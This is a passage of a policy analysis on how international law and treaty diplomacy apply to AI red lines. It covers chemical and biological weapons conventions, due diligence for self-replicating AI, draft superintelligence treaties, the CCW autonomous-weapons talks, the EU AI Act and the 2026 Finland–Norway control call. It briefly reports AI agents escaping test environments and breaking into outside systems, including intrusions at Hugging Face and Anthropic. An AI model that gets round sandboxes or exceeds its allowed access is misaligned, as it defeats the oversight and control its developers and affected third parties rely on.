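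American law provides some evidence of this. A memo from the Institute for Law & AI assesses which existing US statutes the government could use to regulate advanced AI models. It lists the Defense Production Act and export controls as particularly promising. The statutes that implement the biological and chemical weapons conventions are in a lower group with copyright and antitrust law, even though they are the closest in subject to the red line.

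AI may also weaken the treaties themselves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals by structure and class, whereas software can now search millions of molecules for ones that act like a known nerve agent but belong to a different class. It concludes that individuals could bypass the lists. This is right about monitoring but overstates the legal gap. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. The lists determine which chemicals companies must declare and which plants inspectors visit, so a new compound could escape monitoring but would still be illegal as a weapon.

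The existing institutions differ greatly in what they can check. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs about 100 international officials to enforce its convention (Uppsala University, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system. According to War on the Rocks, one reason is that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it is full of commercial secrets. Negotiations over an inspection protocol also failed because of ordinary disputes about confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

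None of these bodies has authority over an AI developer. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering* notes that AI companies now employ specialists who in effect do the work of weapons inspectors. These specialists report to a chief executive and a board in a competitive market, whereas treaty inspectors answer to governments. The chemical weapons organisation has 193 member states and has studied AI, but it can only advise the companies whose models concern it.

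Governments could close part of this gap without a new treaty. The controls in Resolution 1540 cover technology on a country's own control lists that could be used to design or produce weapons of mass destruction. By listing AI models with dangerous biological or chemical capabilities, a government could bring them under this existing duty. But it doesn't have to list them, and other governments could leave them off.

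### What existing law requires for self-replication and loss of control

No treaty mentions an AI system that copies itself or that nobody can shut down. The closest rule is the duty to prevent harm to other countries, which began with a pollution case. Fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farms in the US state of Washington, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible because no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that seriously injures another. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British ships in Albanian waters. The court never established who had laid the mines, but ruled against Albania because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

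Lawyers derive the duty of due diligence from such cases. A state must take reasonable care, but it does not have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, applied this duty to hazardous activities. It said governments should require advance authorisation for them, assess the risks and notify countries that might be harmed. The commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is close to how many researchers describe loss of control over AI.

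In Just Security, Talita Dias applies the duty to AI agents. States may not use agents to interfere coercively in another country's affairs or to cause physical harm there. When they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory, they also "arguably" have to take care to prevent harm to governments, companies and individuals abroad. A conscientious government could build quite a demanding licensing system on that basis.

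That claim is open to dispute, however. The commission's 2001 articles concern harm through "physical consequences", and states have never turned them into a treaty. In 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed that governments must use due diligence to protect the climate, including by regulating private companies, but that opinion concerns the environment. Copying software onto a foreign server looks more like a cyber operation than like smoke crossing a border. For cyber operations, a UN expert group that included China, Russia and the United States agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, but it presented this as a voluntary norm.

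Due diligence also depends on what a state knew or should have known. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three earlier intrusions it had missed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. Anthropic had wrongly believed the test environments were sealed. If Anthropic did not know about the intrusions, its government could hardly have known either, unless the law had required the company to look for them.

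A state can also be held responsible for the act itself when a government body runs the AI. If any target of AISI's misbehaving agents had been abroad, another state could have argued that Britain was directly responsible for the test. It is unsettled whether an AI agent's unplanned acts count as acts of the officials who started it. The argument mostly fails when a private developer runs the AI. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to hold the United States responsible for abuses by Nicaraguan rebels whom it had financed, trained and equipped, because it had not controlled those operations. Licensing an AI company involves much less control than the United States had over the rebels.

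Self-replication makes the problem worse. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) warned that harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction, and imagined an international agency to enforce global red lines. If an AI system copied itself onto servers in four countries, each country's government would have a duty to act once it learned of the copy there. By then, the government of the developer's home country might be unable to do anything useful.

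Human rights law adds a duty that does not depend on damage to another state. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, held in 2018 that governments must protect people's lives from foreseeable threats, including those from companies' activities. This duty extends to people abroad when the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The committee also said that nobody should develop autonomous weapons for use unless their use respects the right to life. But its interpretations do not bind states. The treaty also constrains the two countries with the leading AI developers least, because China has signed it without ratifying it and the United States denies that it applies abroad.

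All these duties concern harm and reasonable care, whereas the red lines concern what an AI system can do. A government that required good security and regular tests could let a company train a model that can replicate itself and still satisfy every rule described here. Existing law therefore supports something like the regulated tier for autonomous weapons, but it does not clearly support prohibiting self-replication or systems that people cannot stop.

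### Two proposals from international lawyers

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from the leaders of technology companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such warnings could also affect governments' existing duties of due diligence, which depend on what a government knows. A government that has heard a company's chief executive describe a catastrophic risk will find it harder to plead ignorance. But officials can learn very little from a general warning that AI is dangerous about which model to inspect or what to look for, so a court would probably want evidence of a more specific danger before finding that a government had been careless.

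Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group through which lawyers can act while governments are stuck. It formed during the COVID-19 pandemic and issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure, each signed by more than 100 leading experts. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group started because various official efforts were "all stalemated", and that it plans to take up AI.

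This method is attractive because no government can veto a statement by law professors, as it can a decision in the CCW. It also suits a field where old rules must be applied to new facts. Talita Dias and Rashmin Sagoo argue in Just Security that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology through what they call evolutionary interpretation, but they concede that enforcement mechanisms are "notoriously scarce".

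The method works less well where there is no rule to interpret. Lawyers could clarify what Resolution 1540 requires of a government whose companies build models with dangerous chemical skills. They could not derive a ban on self-replication from the smelter case, and would persuade few governments if they tried. The weapons talks show that the method also carries a risk, because every authoritative account of how existing law applies gives opponents of a treaty another document to cite when they say that existing law is enough. Experts who want new law should therefore specify what existing law leaves out.

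Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the process by which developers build and deploy frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Regulating this process has advantages for the red lines on self-replication and loss of control. Inspectors could check whether a company had tested a model for replication, limited its internet access and rehearsed a shutdown, without first agreeing at what point the model became dangerous. Such requirements would also give due diligence the specific content it lacks, because governments would know what counted as reasonable care.

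But a company can follow a process and still produce the outcome that everyone fears. Anthropic had a procedure for isolating its test environments, and its agents got out because somebody had misunderstood the arrangements. An independent auditor might well have caught this, which is a good argument for audits. An auditor's options are less clear when a model passes every check and is still dangerous. For that case, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit large projects and have the authority to pause them.

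An international version would also need support from a wider range of governments. In August, Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, also by Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, compared three dominant approaches among democracies: the European Union's rights-based regulation, the American preference for markets and innovation, and a middle way in Japan and Canada. Even if all these democracies adopted compatible audits, China's developers would be outside the system. Independent auditing is much harder to establish where the state does not want outsiders in its companies.

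### A draft treaty that starts from nothing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new treaty instead of interpreting existing law. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They support a ban for the reason given in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that if anyone builds such a system with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. The rest of the treaty makes sense only if a government accepts that the risk is at least serious, though Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough.

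The treaty's main rule would prohibit anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models.

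To enforce the limit, governments would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Better algorithms could still make small training runs dangerous, so the treaty would also restrict research towards superintelligence, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, because an algorithm, unlike a chip, may exist only in a researcher's head.

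Much of the design comes from or resembles weapons treaties. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which most countries give up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear power. The draft likewise suggests offering its members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Tracking chips is comparable to tracking uranium because both are scarce and essential, chips to large models and uranium to nuclear weapons. The draft also allows challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of a suspicious site in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years, so the right to demand an inspection may have little practical effect.

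*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites the blinding-laser protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It acknowledges that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law. A note in *Article IX*, from the same source, suggests extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. States normally agree that an act is monstrous before individuals are held criminally responsible for it in this way, but here criminal responsibility would have to help create that agreement.

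In the talk, Scher said to take these precedents as evidence that states have done comparable things before, not that the treaty would be routine. That reading is fair, because the nuclear and chemical treaties limit a few materials with a few military uses, whereas this one would limit the main input of a large civilian industry. The draft concedes that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' technological lead and cause losses in financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

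The treaty's hardest legal problem is countries that do not join. The United States and China would form the initial executive council and lead a coalition that would use sanctions and export controls and, if necessary, "disrupt" superintelligence projects. But a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter forbids attacking that state's data centres except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. One possible solution is for the United States and China to ask the Security Council to impose the main limits on every country, as it did in Resolution 1540 for private access to weapons of mass destruction. This would work only if Britain, France and Russia did not use their vetoes.

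### Where a new treaty would add most

A new treaty seems least useful where existing law is strongest. Governments have already outlawed biological and chemical weapons and promised to stop private groups from making them, so also promising not to let AI help make them would change very little. For AI self-replication and loss of control, a treaty would have to create the prohibition.

The history of chemical weapons partly contradicts this. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and by the end of the century the legal basis for a stricter treaty was very firm. But the protocol did not stop states from making or storing the weapons, many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them, and Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s although it was a party. The Chemical Weapons Convention then added much to a rule that states already accepted,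 including the destruction of stockpiles, declarations by industry and regular inspections.

A treaty on AI and weapons of mass destruction would be useful if it required developers to test models before release, set a minimum standard for safeguards and gave inspectors access to the test results, since no current treaty imposes these duties. If it only restated the existing ban, it would add nothing new, like the prohibited tier in the IHL-only version of the autonomous weapons approach. The new requirements would also be easier to defend than most AI rules, because supporters could present them as a way of carrying out promises that nearly every government has already made. Supporters might not need a separate treaty if members of the two conventions were willing to adopt the same requirements there.

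Opponents of a red line on weapons of mass destruction can argue that existing law is enough, and supporters can cite the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Opponents of a red line on loss of control can hardly make that argument, because so little law covers it. A government that opposed this red line would have to argue that the danger is too remote or that companies can manage it themselves. Supporters would then need evidence about AI systems more than legal arguments.

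## Whether adding a regulated tier wins more states

New prohibitions on self-replication or loss of control would need governments to accept them. Supporters of the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons believe the regulated tier helps persuade governments, because one that would never give up all its autonomous weapons might give up the worst of them if it could keep the rest. Support for a treaty has grown a great deal since campaigners began asking for both tiers, but much of that growth may have other causes, and few of the governments with the most to give up have changed their positions much.

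### Five counts of support

Campaigners and journalists quote several figures for the number of states behind a treaty. The figures differ because they count different things.

| What the states did | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons | 26 in April 2018, 30 in 2020 |
| Expressed support for a legally binding instrument | 130 by August 2026 |
| Declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text | 46 in November 2025, over 70 in March 2026 |
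| Supported a binding protocol or were open to one | 98 in November 2026, by the campaign's count |
| Voted for the yearly General Assembly resolution | 164 in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025, 163 in 2026 |

The figure of 130 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The CCW has 128 parties, so the count must include some states outside the convention, whose views do not affect what the CCW decides.

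The count of 30 states in 2020 and the count of 130 today measure different things, so they don't show that support has more than quadrupled. The 2020 count would have excluded a government that wanted limits on autonomous weapons but no ban, while today's count would include it even if its position hadn't changed.

The position in the third row is the most demanding. As Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) explains, these states made a joint statement, which Brazil submitted to the CCW as a working paper. They said that the GGE's text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, that they were ready to move towards negotiations, and that others should support the same goal. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined on 12 November 2025, bringing the group to 46. The big increase came during one week of GGE meetings in March 2026, when the states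 that joined included a group of African states, according to Varella. Human Rights Watch's count of 76 states in favour of negotiations came later in 2026.

The November count of 98 states includes some that were only open to a protocol, so it isn't comparable with the series that runs from 46 to 76. It is also lower than 130, even though being open to a protocol is a weaker commitment than supporting one. This is most likely because the campaign counted positions at one conference, while the larger figure draws on everything governments have said to date.

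The General Assembly votes are the easiest to win and the least informative. The totals in the table come from the Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, often with a different result. The 2024 resolution, for example, won 161 votes in the committee and 166 in the full Assembly. None of these resolutions obliges anyone to negotiate a treaty, and in 2023 the United States and Britain both voted in favour while opposing a treaty. Support in the committee has also not grown since 2023, while the campaign's other counts have risen. Evidence that the two-tier design is winning over governments therefore has to come from those other counts.

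### The governments that stayed out

**Russia** has been the most consistent opponent of new binding rules, and the arrival of a regulated tier did not change its position.

**The United States** once proposed two tiers itself. In 2023 it submitted draft articles to the GGE with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles combined prohibitions with other regulatory measures, but all of these were based on existing IHL and created no new law. In the same year the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. In November 2025 it voted against the General Assembly resolution. Varella connects its rejection of the term "human control" in March 2026 to a dispute a few weeks earlier, in which the US government pressed Anthropic to relax terms of use that forbid fully autonomous weapons without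 human oversight.

**Israel** holds that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons could make attacks more accurate. **India** considers a binding instrument premature. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023, but it takes part in the CCW talks and does not object to continuing them.

**China** is harder to classify. In 2018 it announced support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and campaigners counted it among the states calling for a ban. A 2022 Chinese working paper divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, indiscriminate, able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations, and impossible to stop once started. If a weapon must have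 all five features, the prohibition covers almost nothing, because armies don't want weapons they can't stop. But the description closely resembles what the organisers of the AI red lines mean by loss of control, so China may find that red line easier to accept than a serious restriction on its drones.

In 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise between a treaty and nothing. In 2022, they and five other European countries (Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden) endorsed a two-tier approach in which states would renounce weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. Britain instead joined the American draft articles and has preferred guidance on how existing law applies.

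### Did the second tier move any of them?

France and Germany are the best evidence that adding a regulated tier won more states. None of the 30 states that called for a ban in 2020 belonged to NATO. Two years later five NATO members, including France and Germany, two of Europe's largest arms producers, were willing to describe some autonomous weapons as unacceptable and to renounce them. They seem unlikely to have done so in a text that threatened their air defences. Stop Killer Robots also noted that the 46 states of November 2025 included some that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Permission to keep most of their weapons should matter to governments like these, and some of them did change their positions.

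But they accepted only a way of sorting weapons, which does not commit them to a treaty. The same applies to the United States and China, which each proposed a two-tier text. The American text contained no new obligations, and the Chinese text prohibited almost nothing. The second tier seems to have made it easier for governments to agree on the content of possible rules. But Russia and the United States object mainly to being bound, and permitting more weapons does not answer that objection.

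The regulated tier may even have discouraged some governments. A treaty that only prohibited a narrow class of weapons would not affect a navy's missile defences. A two-tier treaty would subject those defences to rules about duration, area, testing and human control, which is an additional burden for a country with many such systems. The drafting record offers some support for this, since the American and Israeli delegations objected to "human control", a condition of the regulated tier. They had less reason to oppose the prohibited tier, which added so little to existing law.

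The second tier also does not explain the sudden growth in March 2026. The GGE's draft had contained both tiers for well over a year, and its structure did not change that week. The growth came from a group of African states joining at once, which looks like the result of diplomacy within the group. Most of those states are not leading developers of autonomous weapons, so permission to keep such weapons mattered less to them than to France. If the second tier had driven the growth, one would expect the countries with the largest arsenals to have joined in the greatest numbers.

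A good deal else happened in the same years:

- Russia's invasion of Ukraine led both armies to put more and more autonomous functions into their drones, so diplomats could no longer treat the subject as hypothetical.
- Chatbots made AI a matter of general public concern from the end of 2022.
- Regional conferences, beginning in Costa Rica in February 2023, brought in governments that had rarely spoken in Geneva.
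- Guterres set 2026 as a target for concluding a treaty.
- The GGE produced a draft. A government can much more easily declare itself ready to negotiate when it can read what it would be negotiating.

The available figures cannot separate these influences. The campaign did not ask one group of governments for a ban and a similar group for two tiers, and it changed its demand at roughly the same time as outside conditions changed. A list of governments that rejected a ban, later accepted a treaty and gave the regulated tier as their reason would be better evidence than any of the totals, but no such list seems to exist.

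The second tier was probably close to necessary to win the support of countries such as France and Germany, but it probably contributed little to the support of most others. This is a real benefit, because the treaty would be weaker without countries like France and Germany, but it falls well short of showing that two tiers can bring in governments put off by a ban.

### The objection to "ban or bust"

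Some researchers, including Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, think the campaign's insistence on a treaty is an obstacle. In an opinion piece for Transformer, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard blames a "ban or bust" mentality for narrowing people's idea of success to whether states negotiate a binding treaty.

According to research by Blanchard and a colleague, officials disagree about how restrictive the rules should be and whether they should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. They also disagree about whether treaties, political commitments or continued dialogue do most to change what states do. Some want to settle everything at once because they fear a modest agreement would use up the opportunity for a better one. Others would accept a political declaration or shared guidance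 now and build on it later.

These differences rarely come out in UN meetings, where speaking time is short and governments keep their real positions confidential. Blanchard concludes that states may agree on more than they realise, or the hidden differences may make agreement harder than it looks, and that nobody will know which until governments are more open about what they want.

The September 2026 report suggests that both are true, since governments that disagree about a treaty accepted the same text while meaning different things by "control". The November mandate is also the kind of step an incrementalist would recommend.

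However, there is little evidence that the campaign's demand blocked progress. Stop Killer Robots told governments in August that it would accept nothing less than negotiations on a binding instrument. Governments that disagreed could still accept less, and in November they did. The number of states ready to negotiate also grew fastest in the year the campaign pressed this demand hardest. Under a consensus rule, the main obstacle is a government that does not want binding law, and it would remain an obstacle even if campaigners were more flexible.

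Blanchard's argument is stronger as advice to governments. A state that supports a treaty can use the agreed limits in its own weapons reviews, or adopt them jointly with allies, while it waits. The modest, non-binding commitments that incrementalists favour can prepare the way for a treaty, but the next government can easily drop them. The American political declaration was a step of this kind, and two years after launching it the United States voted against a resolution that it had previously supported.

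### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a similar design. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including using AI to score people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, or to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A much longer list of high-risk uses remains legal, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The maximum fine is 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3 per cent for most other breaches. The Act does not cover military uses.

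None of the three red lines is on the banned list. The Act covers them under separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, lists loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those risks. The EU has therefore regulated the dangers that the red-lines campaign wants to prohibit.

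All 27 EU governments endorsed the final text of the AI Act in February 2024, but this may not prove that two tiers win broad support, because negotiators also narrowed a prohibition to get the governments' agreement. The European Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, while governments wanted their police to be able to use it. The compromise kept the ban but allowed exceptions, such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, subject to authorisation. In effect, this moved part of a prohibited practice into the regulated tier. Campaigners for AI red lines should expect governments to ask for the same thing, since a regulated tier lets them propose regulating whatever they do not want to prohibit.

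The regulated tier was also controversial. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They accepted a compromise within weeks, partly because a qualified majority of EU governments can pass a law that also binds those that voted against it. A government that could be outvoted has good reason to settle for the best terms it can get. Governments in the CCW lack that incentive because they can refuse a treaty and remain unbound.

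### A call for oversight without prohibitions

On 21 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins from recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, and then makes three requests:

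- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

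There is no list of prohibitions. The nearest thing to a red line is the statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which does not specify what anyone would have to stop doing. The thresholds also differ from red lines, because crossing one would lead to a meeting and would not be a breach. The first request asks companies to include mandatory testing in their protocols, which is a little odd because only governments can make a test mandatory for an unwilling company.

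The call began with 20 countries and the European Commission. Reports of the launch often said 22 countries, but that is the number of people who signed, who include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) confirms the figure of 20. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. By 25 September there were 26, including France, which had joined on the 23rd, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026), which used the Norwegian government's list. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had not joined by then, and von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states individually.

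The list of signatories only loosely matches states' positions on autonomous weapons. Türkiye signed through its foreign minister, although it rejects any step towards a binding treaty on those weapons. Its signature suggests that governments readily endorse oversight when the text creates no obligations. Austria and Brazil, which have done as much as any state to promote such a treaty, were not among the original signatories, perhaps only because the organisers had not reached them before the launch.

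Some campaigners thought the call left out the most important part. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the appeals that leaders made that week but demanded "practical solutions": licences that require companies to guarantee their systems are controllable, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Aguirre also proposed that countries bar from their markets companies that fail basic safety requirements. This would give the 26 countries some influence over American and Chinese developers without requiring either government to sign a treaty.

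In November, a smaller group of governments signed a second text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, all of which had already backed the September call. They agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control and misuse for weapons of mass destruction, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but the US government did not. The declaration asks somewhat more of its signatories than the September call did, and only six governments had joined, though it was still open to new signatures.

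### What keeps the United States and China out

If prohibitions were the reason the leading AI powers stayed out of international agreements, they would probably sign texts that contain none. This can be tested against four such texts, all non-binding.

| Text | Governments | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
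| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 26 by 25 September, and the Commission's president | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The Bletchley Declaration described the risks of AI, including intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, as Computer Weekly reported. In Seoul, governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes the statement as short on specifics. The Paris text was milder still. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) quotes its priority of making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain still opted out. The British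 government complained that the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and had too little to say on national security, so a stronger text might have been more likely to win Britain's support.

None of the texts contained prohibitions, so prohibitions cannot explain these refusals. A change of president explains the American pattern better, since the Biden administration signed the first two texts and the Trump administration signed neither of the others. But the table can't show how many signatures would have been lost by adding red lines, because nobody has asked the same governments to choose between a version with prohibitions and one without. Some of the 26 might have refused to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call if it had banned anything.

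President Trump gave the American government's reasons on 22 September, the day after the call's launch. In a speech to the General Assembly he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised not to stifle the growth of AI, which he called "bigger than the industrial revolution", and said the Department of Justice would watch it closely. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, pointed out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for such oversight.

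Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington three days later. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", almost the wording of the call that China had not signed. Trump intended to leave American regulation "exactly where it is", but the two sides discussed a way to notify each other about AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) calls the result a safety channel, while *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

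Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On the 20th, as the CCW's Review Conference was ending in Geneva, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement's scope is unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as applying to major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word American diplomats had resisted in Geneva.

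Still, Bessent described a prohibition with no regulated tier. It restricts what AI may do alone but includes no standards, inspections or new institution. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had similarly agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the UN, Trump objected to international oversight, which is what the regulated tier of an AI agreement would consist of. So Washington and Beijing might prefer a short list of prohibitions to one with regulation attached, the reverse of what the two-tier strategy assumes. But without testing or inspection, neither government could tell whether the other was complying.

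## How the consensus rule and the choice of forum shape the outcome

The CCW works by consensus, so a government that dislikes a proposed treaty can stop others from negotiating it there, as well as decline to join it. This is how 98 states could support a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, or be open to one, and still leave the Review Conference of November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate it. The campaign for AI red lines has no official forum yet, so it can still argue for different rules.

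### How one state can stop a decision

The CCW decides by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". When the chair puts a proposal to the delegations, those that dislike it but stay silent count as agreeing. If even one objects, the chair has to change the proposal or drop it.

States can object to almost anything a meeting has to agree on, including its agenda. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) gives several examples from that year. In March Russia refused to accept the GGE's agenda because its officials could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the group spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July Russia and India interrupted a campaigner to argue that non-governmental organisations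 could not comment on the draft report, but the chair let the campaigner continue. Russia also wanted the report to record that the group had discussed substance on only two days, although the group had done so in March and throughout the July meeting.

An objector is strongest when it would be content with no decision. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) pointed out in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the GGE's mandate ran only to the end of 2026. If the Review Conference had failed to agree on a new mandate, supporters of a treaty would have lost their main official talks. Russia, which wanted no new rules, would have lost very little. It could therefore keep refusing until the text was only slightly better for the majority than no agreement.

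Russia probably has good enough reasons to block a CCW protocol early, even though a protocol binds only the states that join it and Russia could stay out. A protocol would give everyone else a standard for judging Russian weapons, and it might discourage other countries from buying them or supplying parts.

The convention does not strictly require consensus, as Rosert and Sauer noted in 2020, so the majority could in theory insist on a vote. That would break with decades of practice, and the military powers, whose presence is the forum's main attraction, might stop attending. The majority would then have a treaty without those powers, which it could have negotiated in another forum.

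### Rival plans before the conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their draft mandate, which would have given an expert group 25 days over three sessions in 2027 to negotiate a protocol and required it to submit a draft to the CCW's annual meeting later that year. The proposal required negotiators to build on the elements that the GGE had agreed in September, but did not list any prohibitions or restrictions itself.

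Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days later, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any of those five that is a party to the CCW could have blocked the same proposal there.

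The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, according to Jurist, and proposed a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed that timetable and said governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises the Guardian report of her reply. Five years is a long time for a non-binding text, and would make more sense if the purpose were to keep discussing the subject while the technology developed.

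Russia repeated that existing law was enough. It cited its own earlier working paper, in which it had argued that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and do so by consensus.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

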